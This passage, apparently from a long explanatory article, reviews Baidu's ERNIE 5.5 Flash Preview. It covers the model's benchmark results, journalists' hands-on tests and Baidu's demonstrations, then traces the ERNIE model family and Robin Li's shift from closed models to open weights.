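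Code Arena tests building web pages, which was one of the aims of Baidu's post-training. Voters can open the source code, but they mainly judge the running application, and few will check whether another programmer could maintain the code. The score is therefore good evidence for someone who wants a new web page or a prototype. DeepSWE is closer to the work of a developer who wants to change one function in a large repository, and the Preview trailed both Hy4 and DeepSeek's model on that test in Baidu's own table.

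### Other independent evaluators

Code Arena is the only outside ranking that 钛媒体 and 紫牛新闻 cite for the Preview. Local Model Watch points out that every score it reproduces comes from the publisher.

Artificial Analysis would be an obvious source for a second opinion. Version 5.0 of its Intelligence Index combines nine evaluations, including Terminal-Bench 4.0 and a version of AutomationBench. The Preview led the other open models on both tests in Baidu's comparison, so the index could check those leads directly. It also includes AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge and how often a model invents an answer. This would be useful because the Base was slightly weak on short factual questions in Chinese.

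Artificial Analysis' *ERNIE 5.0 Thinking Previewの知能、性能、料金の分析* gives no intelligence score or speed for the earlier ERNIE 5.0 Thinking Preview because that model had no public API. This obstacle to testing doesn't apply to ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview.

### Hands-on tests by journalists

钛媒体 published the most extensive trial, on 12 November. Its journalists chose the tasks themselves and started with a personality quiz about friendship, which the model built in a little over two minutes. They asked for six questions about situations such as losing touch with an old friend. The answers had to count towards three scores, and the last page had to show a character type with a short interpretation that users could copy.

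The journalists liked the page because it lacked what they saw as the "plastic" feel of many AI-made designs. The model had chosen a grid layout, muted colours and the look of an old paper file. It had also added details they hadn't requested, such as how users moved from one question to the next.

The journalists' results with two games were more mixed. A 3D version of five in a row was ready in under two minutes and looked good, but they noted that most models now produce similar results for such a simple game. A business board game similar to Monopoly took almost 20 minutes. It had its own characters, industries and shops, and the journalists found it easy to learn and praised its balance of luck and strategy.

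For its video test, 钛媒体 used an English request already popular on social media, for 15 seconds of Western art history. After 40 minutes, the model delivered a clip that ran from cave paintings through classical sculpture, Renaissance perspective and Impressionist light to modern art. 钛媒体 considered it comparable to clips that leading foreign models had made from the same request. A Chinese version, with bronze patterns and ink painting, took about as long and impressed the journalists more. In further clips, including a dancing dinosaur and an animated trailer for the Odyssey, the scripts impressed them most.

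For the last test, the journalists asked the model for an industry report on the memory-chip market, which had been volatile. They gave it a date and told it to write as a semiconductor analyst with experience in stock research. In under five minutes it produced 32 pages with a title that means roughly "Cracks in the pricing of the supercycle". The article's heading for this test lists a score of 93.8 for the report.

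The speed is a reason to check such a report carefully. At 700 Chinese characters a page, 32 pages come to about 28,000 to 37,000 tokens. Writing them at 200 tokens per second takes between two and a little over three minutes, which leaves at most two or three minutes for finding sources and comparing figures. The model could have looked up a good deal in that time, but an investor would still need to check the prices and forecasts before relying on them.

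雷峰网 tested the model on a harder game, a cartoon comedy in which the player punches parcels back at a dispatch robot to the beat of the music. Its long request also asked for the scene to fill up with small characters that react to the player's successes and failures and all take part in the finale. After several rounds totalling 7 minutes 32 seconds, the model had produced a version that ran, with characters entering one by one, a check of the player's timing and a results screen.

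A request like this is difficult because its parts depend on one another. If the program doesn't reset a character's mood properly, for example, the character may stay nervous after a series of missed beats and set off the wrong reactions in the rest of the scene. 雷峰网 added that a single case couldn't fully show how reliably the model works.

The same applies to 钛媒体's tests. A model that fails one task in ten would still have a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of succeeding at all six of the main tasks. The journalists compared speed with other models but didn't publish those models' results for the same requests. Their article is most useful for its examples of what the model can do from a short request. It also gives some support to the Code Arena result, because the journalists, like the voters, liked the model's well-designed web pages.

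### Baidu's game and film demonstrations

Baidu's own examples are much larger. The best known is 云岫行, the martial-arts game that took the model 11 hours to build. It is set among the stone peaks of Zhangjiajie, in southern China, with an old temple on a cliff. 钛媒体 was impressed by the demonstration and wrote that leading AI models could now build levels similar to those in big-budget games from a little over ten years ago.

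钛媒体 describes the game as the product of code alone. 雷峰网 reports that the model combined existing assets (ready-made parts such as rocks, buildings and characters) made for several generations of Unreal Engine into one project. Fitting old assets into a new version of the engine is real and often tedious work, but the quality of the scenery is partly due to the people who made the assets.

It is also unclear how much help the model had with testing. Trial play revealed a misplaced camera and characters that floated above the ground or ran in the wrong direction. The model then turned each fault into a test, but 雷峰网 doesn't specify whether a person or the model found the faults. If people did, the 11-hour run shows what the model can do with a human tester, which is still useful to a game studio but less remarkable than the model working alone.

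The company also had the model build nearly 100 small mobile games from complete design documents. They cover eight genres, including tower defence, racing, card games and city building, and Baidu presented 24 of them as highlights. Most keep the rules separate from the graphics and always produce the same result from the same moves, so other programs can test them without a screen. A bot can play many rounds to test whether a game is too hard, and a search through the possible positions can establish whether a level has a solution, but a person still has to play a game to judge whether it is fun.

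Some of the films also used outside material. One, just under two minutes long, shows a pelican riding a bicycle through 20 artistic styles, from Saharan rock paintings to a modern code editor. The model wrote more than 10,000 lines of code to draw it, but for three scenes it called an image generator to make the background, then added moving figures, petals and water in code. The idea came from a video creator on the Chinese platform Bilibili. For the music, the model cut 22 existing recordings to match the scenes.

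Baidu gave no number of failed attempts for any of these projects.

### How developers and the press responded

At the launch, the Chinese technology press was friendly but a little cautious. 雷峰网 described ERNIE as a project that had started early but had less influence than people expected, and asked under its headline whether this attempt to catch up was solid enough. It approved of the price and said Baidu was quite restrained in calling its own benchmark scores "competitive". 钛媒体 wrote that ERNIE had once been known as the best "humanities student" among the models, good at natural language and at responding to people's feelings, and that it had now caught up in programming.

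The release of the weights on 24 November attracted much less comment. TechNode covered it in three short paragraphs without a verdict, and 紫牛新闻 mostly repeated the specifications and the Code Arena score. Neither quoted a developer who had tried the weights, gave download numbers, or named a modified version or another company offering the model as a service. Neither linked the release to any investor reaction. Judging by this early coverage, the response was thin, but news reports from the first day or two would miss most of what developers do with a model.

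About ten hours after Baidu last updated the Base's files on Hugging Face, the page showed 13 downloads and 170 likes for the main version, and 11 downloads and 35 likes for the 16-bit version. Hugging Face updates download counts with a delay, and a like takes one click, so these numbers mainly show that some people had noticed the release. They are also weak evidence of interest in the Preview.

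The model's size probably slowed the response. Many of the first comments on a new open model come from people who run it at home, and very few of them have the 200 gigabytes of memory that even the 4-bit version needs. Companies with suitable machines usually test a model for longer and don't always publish the results.

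## The ERNIE family and Baidu's move to open weights

ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview is Baidu's newest general language model but far from its largest. ERNIE 5.0, which came out a year earlier, has more than eight times as many parameters, and Baidu has not released its weights. The November releases followed ten ERNIE 4.5 models that Baidu opened in June 2025, little more than a year after Robin Li told his staff that there wasn't much point in doing so.

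### From ERNIE Bot to ERNIE 5.5

Baidu first used the name ERNIE in 2019 for small models that analysed text, and published the code and weights of several. Its commercial models began with ERNIE Bot, a chatbot launched in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. The models behind it were closed. According to Fortune (2025), Baidu claimed that the chatbot had more than 100 million users by the end of 2023.

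Baidu released **ERNIE 4.5** as a closed model in March 2025 and published weights for the family on 30 June. The ten variants come in five sizes, each as a base model and a post-trained one. The smallest has 0.3 billion parameters and runs on an ordinary laptop. The largest has 424 billion, uses 47 billion of them per token, and accepts images and video as well as text. It does more than three times as much computation per token as ERNIE 5.5 Flash.

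**ERNIE 5.0** followed as a preview in November 2025 and in final form in January 2026. Baidu put its size at 2.4 trillion parameters. The ERNIE Team's *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) adds that the model uses less than 3% of its parameters for each token, which would be fewer than 72 billion.

ERNIE 5.0 can read and produce text, images, audio and video. Baidu trained one model on all four from the start, turning everything into tokens, whereas developers often connect separate image or sound generators to a language model. ERNIE 5.0 writes text one token at a time, builds an image in successively finer versions, and continues a video frame by frame. It replaces ERNIE 4.5's separate text and image experts with a pool shared across everything, though the experts in that pool still specialised, mostly by type of task.

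The same training run also prepared parts of the model to work as smaller models. In **elastic training**, the full model and a randomly chosen part of it learn from the same example. The part may have fewer layers, fewer experts in each layer, or fewer experts per token. Removing layers from an ordinary model usually damages it badly, because each layer depends on the output of earlier ones. A model trained with layers missing loses much less performance when layers are removed. In the ERNIE Team's tests, a part with 35.8% of the full model's parameters, using 53.7% as many per token, performed almost as well as the full model.

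**ERNIE 5.1**, from May 2026, is a smaller model that Baidu cut out of ERNIE 5.0 in this way. If it has the same proportions as the part tested, it has about 860 billion parameters and uses fewer than 39 billion per token. Baidu said that pre-training it cost 6% as much as pre-training comparable models. That figure presumably leaves out most of the cost of ERNIE 5.0, which had to be trained first. The saving is real for a company that needs both models, but the figure is a poor guide to what a newcomer would have to pay for a model like ERNIE 5.1.

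Baidu gave up this saving when it trained ERNIE 5.5 Flash from scratch with a new architecture, but it kept some methods from ERNIE 5.0. Both models use FlashMask and balance their experts without an extra term in the training loss.

| Model | First release | Parameters (per token) | Main features | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 | March 2025 | ten variants, 0.3 to 424 billion (up to 47 billion) | text; four variants also read images and video | open since June 2025 |
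| ERNIE 5.0 | November 2025 | 2.4 trillion (under 72 billion) | reads and produces text, images, audio and video | closed |
| ERNIE 5.1 | May 2026 | smaller than 5.0 | cut out of ERNIE 5.0 | closed |
| ERNIE 5.5 Flash | November 2026 | 280 billion (14 billion) | text only; trained from scratch | open |

### The flagship and the missing larger model

It isn't obvious which of these models is now Baidu's flagship. In its third-quarter results, Baidu called the Preview its latest base model, according to the summary in 杨亮's *百度Q3财报* (2026). Baidu uses "base model" here for any general model, including post-trained ones. The Preview was also the only new general model in 新华网's account of Baidu World, *李彦宏首提“组织进化三原则”，判断AI下一幕是智能组织* (2026).

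The Preview is thus the model Baidu currently promotes most, but ERNIE 5.0 still has the best claim to being the flagship because it is the largest and has the widest range of abilities. For text alone, the strongest could be ERNIE 5.0, ERNIE 5.1 or the Preview. Baidu's comparison table for the Preview includes rivals' models, but the results that Local Model Watch reproduces include no older ERNIE model. A customer who already pays for ERNIE 5.1 would have to test it against the Preview.

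The name "Flash" suggests that a larger ERNIE 5.5 exists or is on its way. Baidu had apparently not announced one when it published the Preview's weights. When the Base came out, the menu on Baidu's release page listed it alongside ERNIE 5.1, 5.0 and 4.5, but no other 5.5 model. The only next step ChinaTechNews expected was a finished version of ERNIE 5.5 Flash.

At Baidu World, Li promised that the company would keep investing in more advanced next-generation general models, according to 每经网's *百度发布两款文心应用模型* (2026). He gave no name, size or date. Either a larger ERNIE 5.5 or an ERNIE 6 would fit this promise.

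### What Robin Li had against open models

In 2024, Chinese technology companies disagreed about whether to open their language models. Caixin's *CX Daily* (2024) described this as one of the great debates in the industry. Zhou Hongyi, who heads the security company 360, called the idea that open models were inferior "nonsense". Li was the best-known defender of closed models.

Li set out his reasons in an internal speech on 11 April 2024, which *Open-Source AI Models Are Relatively Insignificant, Baidu's Li Says* (Liu, 2024) reports in English. His main argument was that a closed model earns the income its developer needs to pay for computing power and talented staff. He thought this was why the best models in both China and the United States were closed, while the open ones were mostly small and unproven at scale.

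He also rejected the comparison with Linux and Android. Programmers outside a company can read the source code of such software and send in corrections, but they can't do this with a model's billions of parameters. Li pointed out that Meta invited others to contribute to its open model Llama but still did nearly all the development itself.

The English version is misleading in two places. It attributes the cost advantage of closed models to better "reasoning". The Chinese word, 推理, can mean reasoning, but it is also the technical term for inference, which means running a finished model. Li was talking about the cost of inference. He expected a closed model to be cheaper to run and quicker to answer than an equally capable open one. "Relatively insignificant" in the title is also a little too strong. Li's phrase was 意义不大, roughly "there isn't much point", and he was referring to the decision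 to open a model.

A few days later, Li told a developer conference in Shenzhen that open models were inefficient, according to TMTPost's list of his remarks. He said Baidu could cut small models out of its large closed model, and that these were better than open models of the same size. Companies that chose an open model because it was free would therefore, he argued, pay more in the end. Baidu later made ERNIE 5.1 by cutting down a larger closed model, although ERNIE 5.1 is not small.

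#### The "wealth trap" and the "IQ tax"

In July 2024, Li made his harshest remark about open models, calling them 智商税, literally an "IQ tax", a common Chinese expression for money people waste because they don't know any better. He meant that anyone who weighed a model's value against the cost of running it would choose a closed one.

ChinaTechNews reports that Li repeatedly called open-source AI a "wealth trap". This is most likely a loose translation of "IQ tax", and it changes the meaning. A "wealth trap" sounds like a warning to developers that they would never earn anything from open models, whereas an IQ tax is something the customer pays. Li also argued that developers earn too little from open models, but separately and in milder words.

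Li's opponents took up the expression. Fu Sheng, who runs the software company Cheetah Mobile, said at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that month that paid closed models were the real tax. TMTPost's *Cheetah Mobile CEO Calls Paid Closed Large Model as "Stupid Tax"* translates the expression as "stupid tax". Readers who know only the English reports could easily attribute it to the wrong side of the debate, or miss that Fu was answering Li.

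Li's speech at the same conference was less combative. *Use of Large Language Models Is More Important Than Tech* (Liu, 2024) reports that Li called open and closed models equally useless without applications. In April, he had similarly told entrepreneurs to focus on applications because they could not compete on the model itself.

#### The argument about idle machines

Li returned to the subject in another internal speech, leaked in September 2024. The English title of Wallstreetcn's *Baidu CEO Robin Li's internal speech on the three major cognitive biases* (2024) is again slightly inaccurate, since 认知误区 means misconceptions. Li said one of the three was that open models save money. Chelsea Sun's *Gap Between AI Development in China and that in the U.S.* (2024) reports that Li considered computing power a critical factor in a model's success and open models too inefficient to narrow the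 gap between China and the United States.

He granted that open models were useful for teaching and research. In business, however, customers of a closed model share its machines, so the machines are busy most of the time. A company that downloads an open model has to pay for its own GPUs even when they are idle.

The prices for ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview support this, since a single user pays far less for Baidu's API than for rented GPUs. That gives small customers a reason not to run a model themselves, but it has little to do with whether the developer publishes the weights. Any cloud provider can share its machines among the users of an open model, just as Baidu does with a closed one.

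Li's other arguments have held up unevenly. Open models are no longer small. Tencent's Hy4, for example, has 770 billion parameters. Li was right about the top of the market, where closed models still lead on the hardest agent tasks. But by November 2026 the best open models were good enough for much paid work.

He was also right that outsiders don't improve a published model's weights the way they improve Linux. But developers learn from one another's published methods, and Baidu has benefited from this. ERNIE 5.5 Flash uses Multi-head Latent Attention, sparse attention and constrained hyper-connections, all of which DeepSeek had described publicly alongside its work on open models.

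### The change in 2025

DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, and within days its chatbot was the most downloaded free app in several countries. On 14 February, Baidu announced that it would open ERNIE 4.5 from 30 June. It had also just decided to make ERNIE Bot free.

Li gave his reason on a call with investors a few days later. He said Baidu had learned from DeepSeek that opening the best models greatly helps their adoption, because people are curious and want to try them. The previous year, he had seen little benefit in opening a model. He didn't withdraw his earlier arguments about income or running costs, and they are compatible with the new one, since a company can earn less from each user of an open model and still gain if many more people use it.

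He was still critical of DeepSeek in April 2025, when he complained that its model was slow, expensive and limited to text. ERNIE 5.5 Flash is also limited to text, but Baidu sells it mainly on its speed and low price.

When Baidu released the ERNIE 4.5 weights, it said it wanted to support research and development. It also released tools for training and running the models, and offered each model for PyTorch, the software most AI developers use, and for PaddlePaddle, Baidu's own alternative. The company evidently hoped some developers who used the models would also adopt its software.

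### Whether November 2026 was a reversal

Baidu reversed its position on open weights in February 2025, and by November 2026 it had offered open ERNIE models for more than 16 months. ChinaTechNews describes the release of ERNIE 5.5 Flash as a "decisive strategic pivot", and it looks like one compared with Li's remarks of 2024, but the same article mentions that Baidu had begun to change its position with ERNIE 4.5.

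Baidu also released the weights of other models in between. Its Hugging Face page had collections for Qianfan-VL, which reads images, ERNIE-Image, which generates them, and Unlimited-OCR, which turns pictures of documents into text. It had no collection for ERNIE 5.0 or 5.1. Baidu was therefore withholding only the weights of its largest general models, and the release of ERNIE 5.5 Flash doesn't make those available.

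The 2025 release was bolder in some respects. The largest ERNIE 4.5 model has more parameters than ERNIE 5.5 Flash, both in total and active per token, and can process images and video. It also belonged to Baidu's newest generation at the time. In November 2026, Baidu again released the weights of a model from its newest generation, but the model was small by Baidu's standards, and the Base came with a more restrictive licence.

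However, Baidu now releases weights much sooner after launch. It published the weights for ERNIE 4.5 after 106 days and those for the Preview after 13, and it published the Base before the API opened. A company that hesitated about open weights would more likely have sold access for a few months first. In this sense November 2026 does mark a change, because Baidu made open weights part of the launch instead of opening the model some time afterward.

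Baidu's move to open weights doesn't cover all its models. On 12 November it also presented two application models, one for fast reasoning and one for the facial expressions of digital presenters. 每经网 reports that Baidu offered them to companies through an API, and doesn't mention weights. Baidu now seems to decide model by model whether to release weights, as it did for its medium-sized general model, rather than having reversed its policy entirely.

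### Why Baidu opens some of its models

#### Pressure from competitors

ChinaTechNews cites unnamed industry observers who see the release as a response to competition, especially from DeepSeek. Li's own statement to investors and the timing, less than four weeks after R1, are much better evidence that the 2025 decision was such a response. Open models from Alibaba's Qwen team had already been popular with developers for some time, so DeepSeek was probably the final push.

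The competition has not let up. 李信马 (2026), in *百度做AI，是“赶晚集”还是长期主义？*, describes how Baidu lost its early lead, and gives figures from the market research company QuestMobile for September 2026:

| App | Monthly users | Uses per person per month |
|---|---:|---:|
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 419 million | 72.0 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 158 million | under 20 |
| DeepSeek | 123 million | 65.9 |

ERNIE's users also opened their app fewer than 20 times a month. These figures explain why Baidu felt it had to act, but they are weak evidence that open weights would help. Doubao, the market leader, runs mainly on closed models. Qwen's weights are among the most popular in the world, yet people use its app far less often than Doubao's or DeepSeek's. Open weights probably matter more to programmers choosing a model for their own product than to people choosing an app.

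By November 2026, Baidu was also under pressure from DeepSeek, Tencent, Xiaomi and Z.ai, which all offered open models that compete with the Preview. A developer who could download any of these would have little reason to use a closed model of the same size unless it was clearly better or cheaper.

#### Cloud sales

A second possible motive is that open models bring business to Baidu's cloud, though this is inferred more from the company's accounts than from its release notes. Baidu earned 8.2 billion yuan from AI cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 94% more than a year before, according to 第一财经's *百度集团：第三季度收入308亿元，净利润14亿元* (2026). Revenue from rented GPUs nearly tripled. The company's total revenue fell by 1% over the same period, so Baidu depends on this growth.

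Infrastructure now makes up about 62% of Baidu's AI revenue. A company that downloads the Preview may well rent Baidu's machines to run it. A free model can therefore produce income, which weakens Li's 2024 argument that only closed models earn money.

Qianfan's revenue from outside customers who pay by the token grew even faster, to 12.6 times the previous year's level. This is weak evidence that open models make money, because the quarter ended on 30 September, before any ERNIE 5.5 model was available, and ERNIE 5.0 and 5.1 were closed. Qianfan also sells other developers' models. The growth shows that demand for AI models of all kinds was rising steeply, and it could have happened without any open ERNIE model. 第一财经 gives only the percentage, so the starting level may also have been low.

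At Baidu World, Baidu presented its newest business, 词元所, an exchange where companies can buy access to models from many suppliers. Baidu checks whether the models are what the sellers say they are and how reliably they run. 新华网 reports that the exchange handled an average of more than 700 billion tokens a day in its first month. The exchange also makes it easier for Baidu to afford to give a model away, because a company that helps sell everyone's models has less to lose when customers choose a competitor's.

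Li expects applications to become more profitable than tokens. In an interview at Baidu World with a digital presenter that Baidu had generated, he said that selling tokens was more profitable only at the present stage. He already held this view in 2024, and it is now an argument for open weights, since a model matters less as a source of income if the applications built on it earn more. Baidu's accounts don't show this shift yet. Revenue from AI applications was flat at 2.6 billion yuan, less than a third of what Baidu earned from infrastructure.

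#### Reaching developers

Baidu explains on its release page for the Base that it hopes to spare more developers the cost of large-scale pre-training, so they can spend their resources on the tasks they care about. According to 雷峰网, the Preview's advantage is its permissive licence.

Unlimited-OCR shows that Baidu can reach developers this way. In June 2026 the model collected 10,000 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, within five days of its release. The figure comes from 财经网's *百度持续加码AI技术投入* (2026), a piece of company publicity, though anyone can check the star count on GitHub. A star is a bookmark, so it shows interest rather than use. Programs that read documents tend to be small enough to run on a single GPU, and many people have documents to try them on. ERNIE 5.5 Flash is too large for most of these people to run, though the companies that adopt it may be more valuable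 to Baidu as customers.

#### Winning back a reputation

Open weights can also help a company that has to prove itself. When Sun Tianxiang took charge of Baidu's general models in July 2026, 雷峰网 wrote that he needed a real victory to convince outsiders that the company could still compete. ERNIE's language abilities had fallen behind, and people inside Baidu largely blamed its training data. The company had considered content from its search engine and its publishing platform Baijiahao very valuable for training, but much of it held the models back once they had to get better at difficult tasks.

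Outsiders can test a downloaded model far more thoroughly than one they reach through an API, and the developer can't secretly swap in a better model during the test. That makes open weights attractive to a developer whose reported scores people may doubt. 雷峰网 does not draw this connection, and Baidu has not given it as a reason for releasing the weights.

Sun, who had led the work on MOSS, may have favoured openness. 雷峰网 counts him among a younger generation who see open models as a natural part of the field. His arrival could help explain why Baidu published the weights so quickly this time, but the company adopted its open-weights policy more than a year before his appointment.

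#### Why the largest models stay closed

All four motives would also apply at least partly to ERNIE 5.0, so they can't by themselves explain why Baidu keeps it closed. Part of the reason is its size. At 4.25 bits per parameter, its weights would take about 1,275 gigabytes, which would leave hardly any room for a KV cache on sixteen 80-gigabyte GPUs. Few developers could run it, and those who could would include the cloud companies that compete with Baidu.

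Li's original argument about income probably still applies here too. Baidu spent far more on its largest model than on ERNIE 5.5 Flash, and can charge for abilities the smaller model lacks, such as producing images and video. Other companies divide their models similarly. Google publishes the weights of its small Gemma models and sells access to Gemini, and Alibaba has kept several of its largest Qwen models closed.
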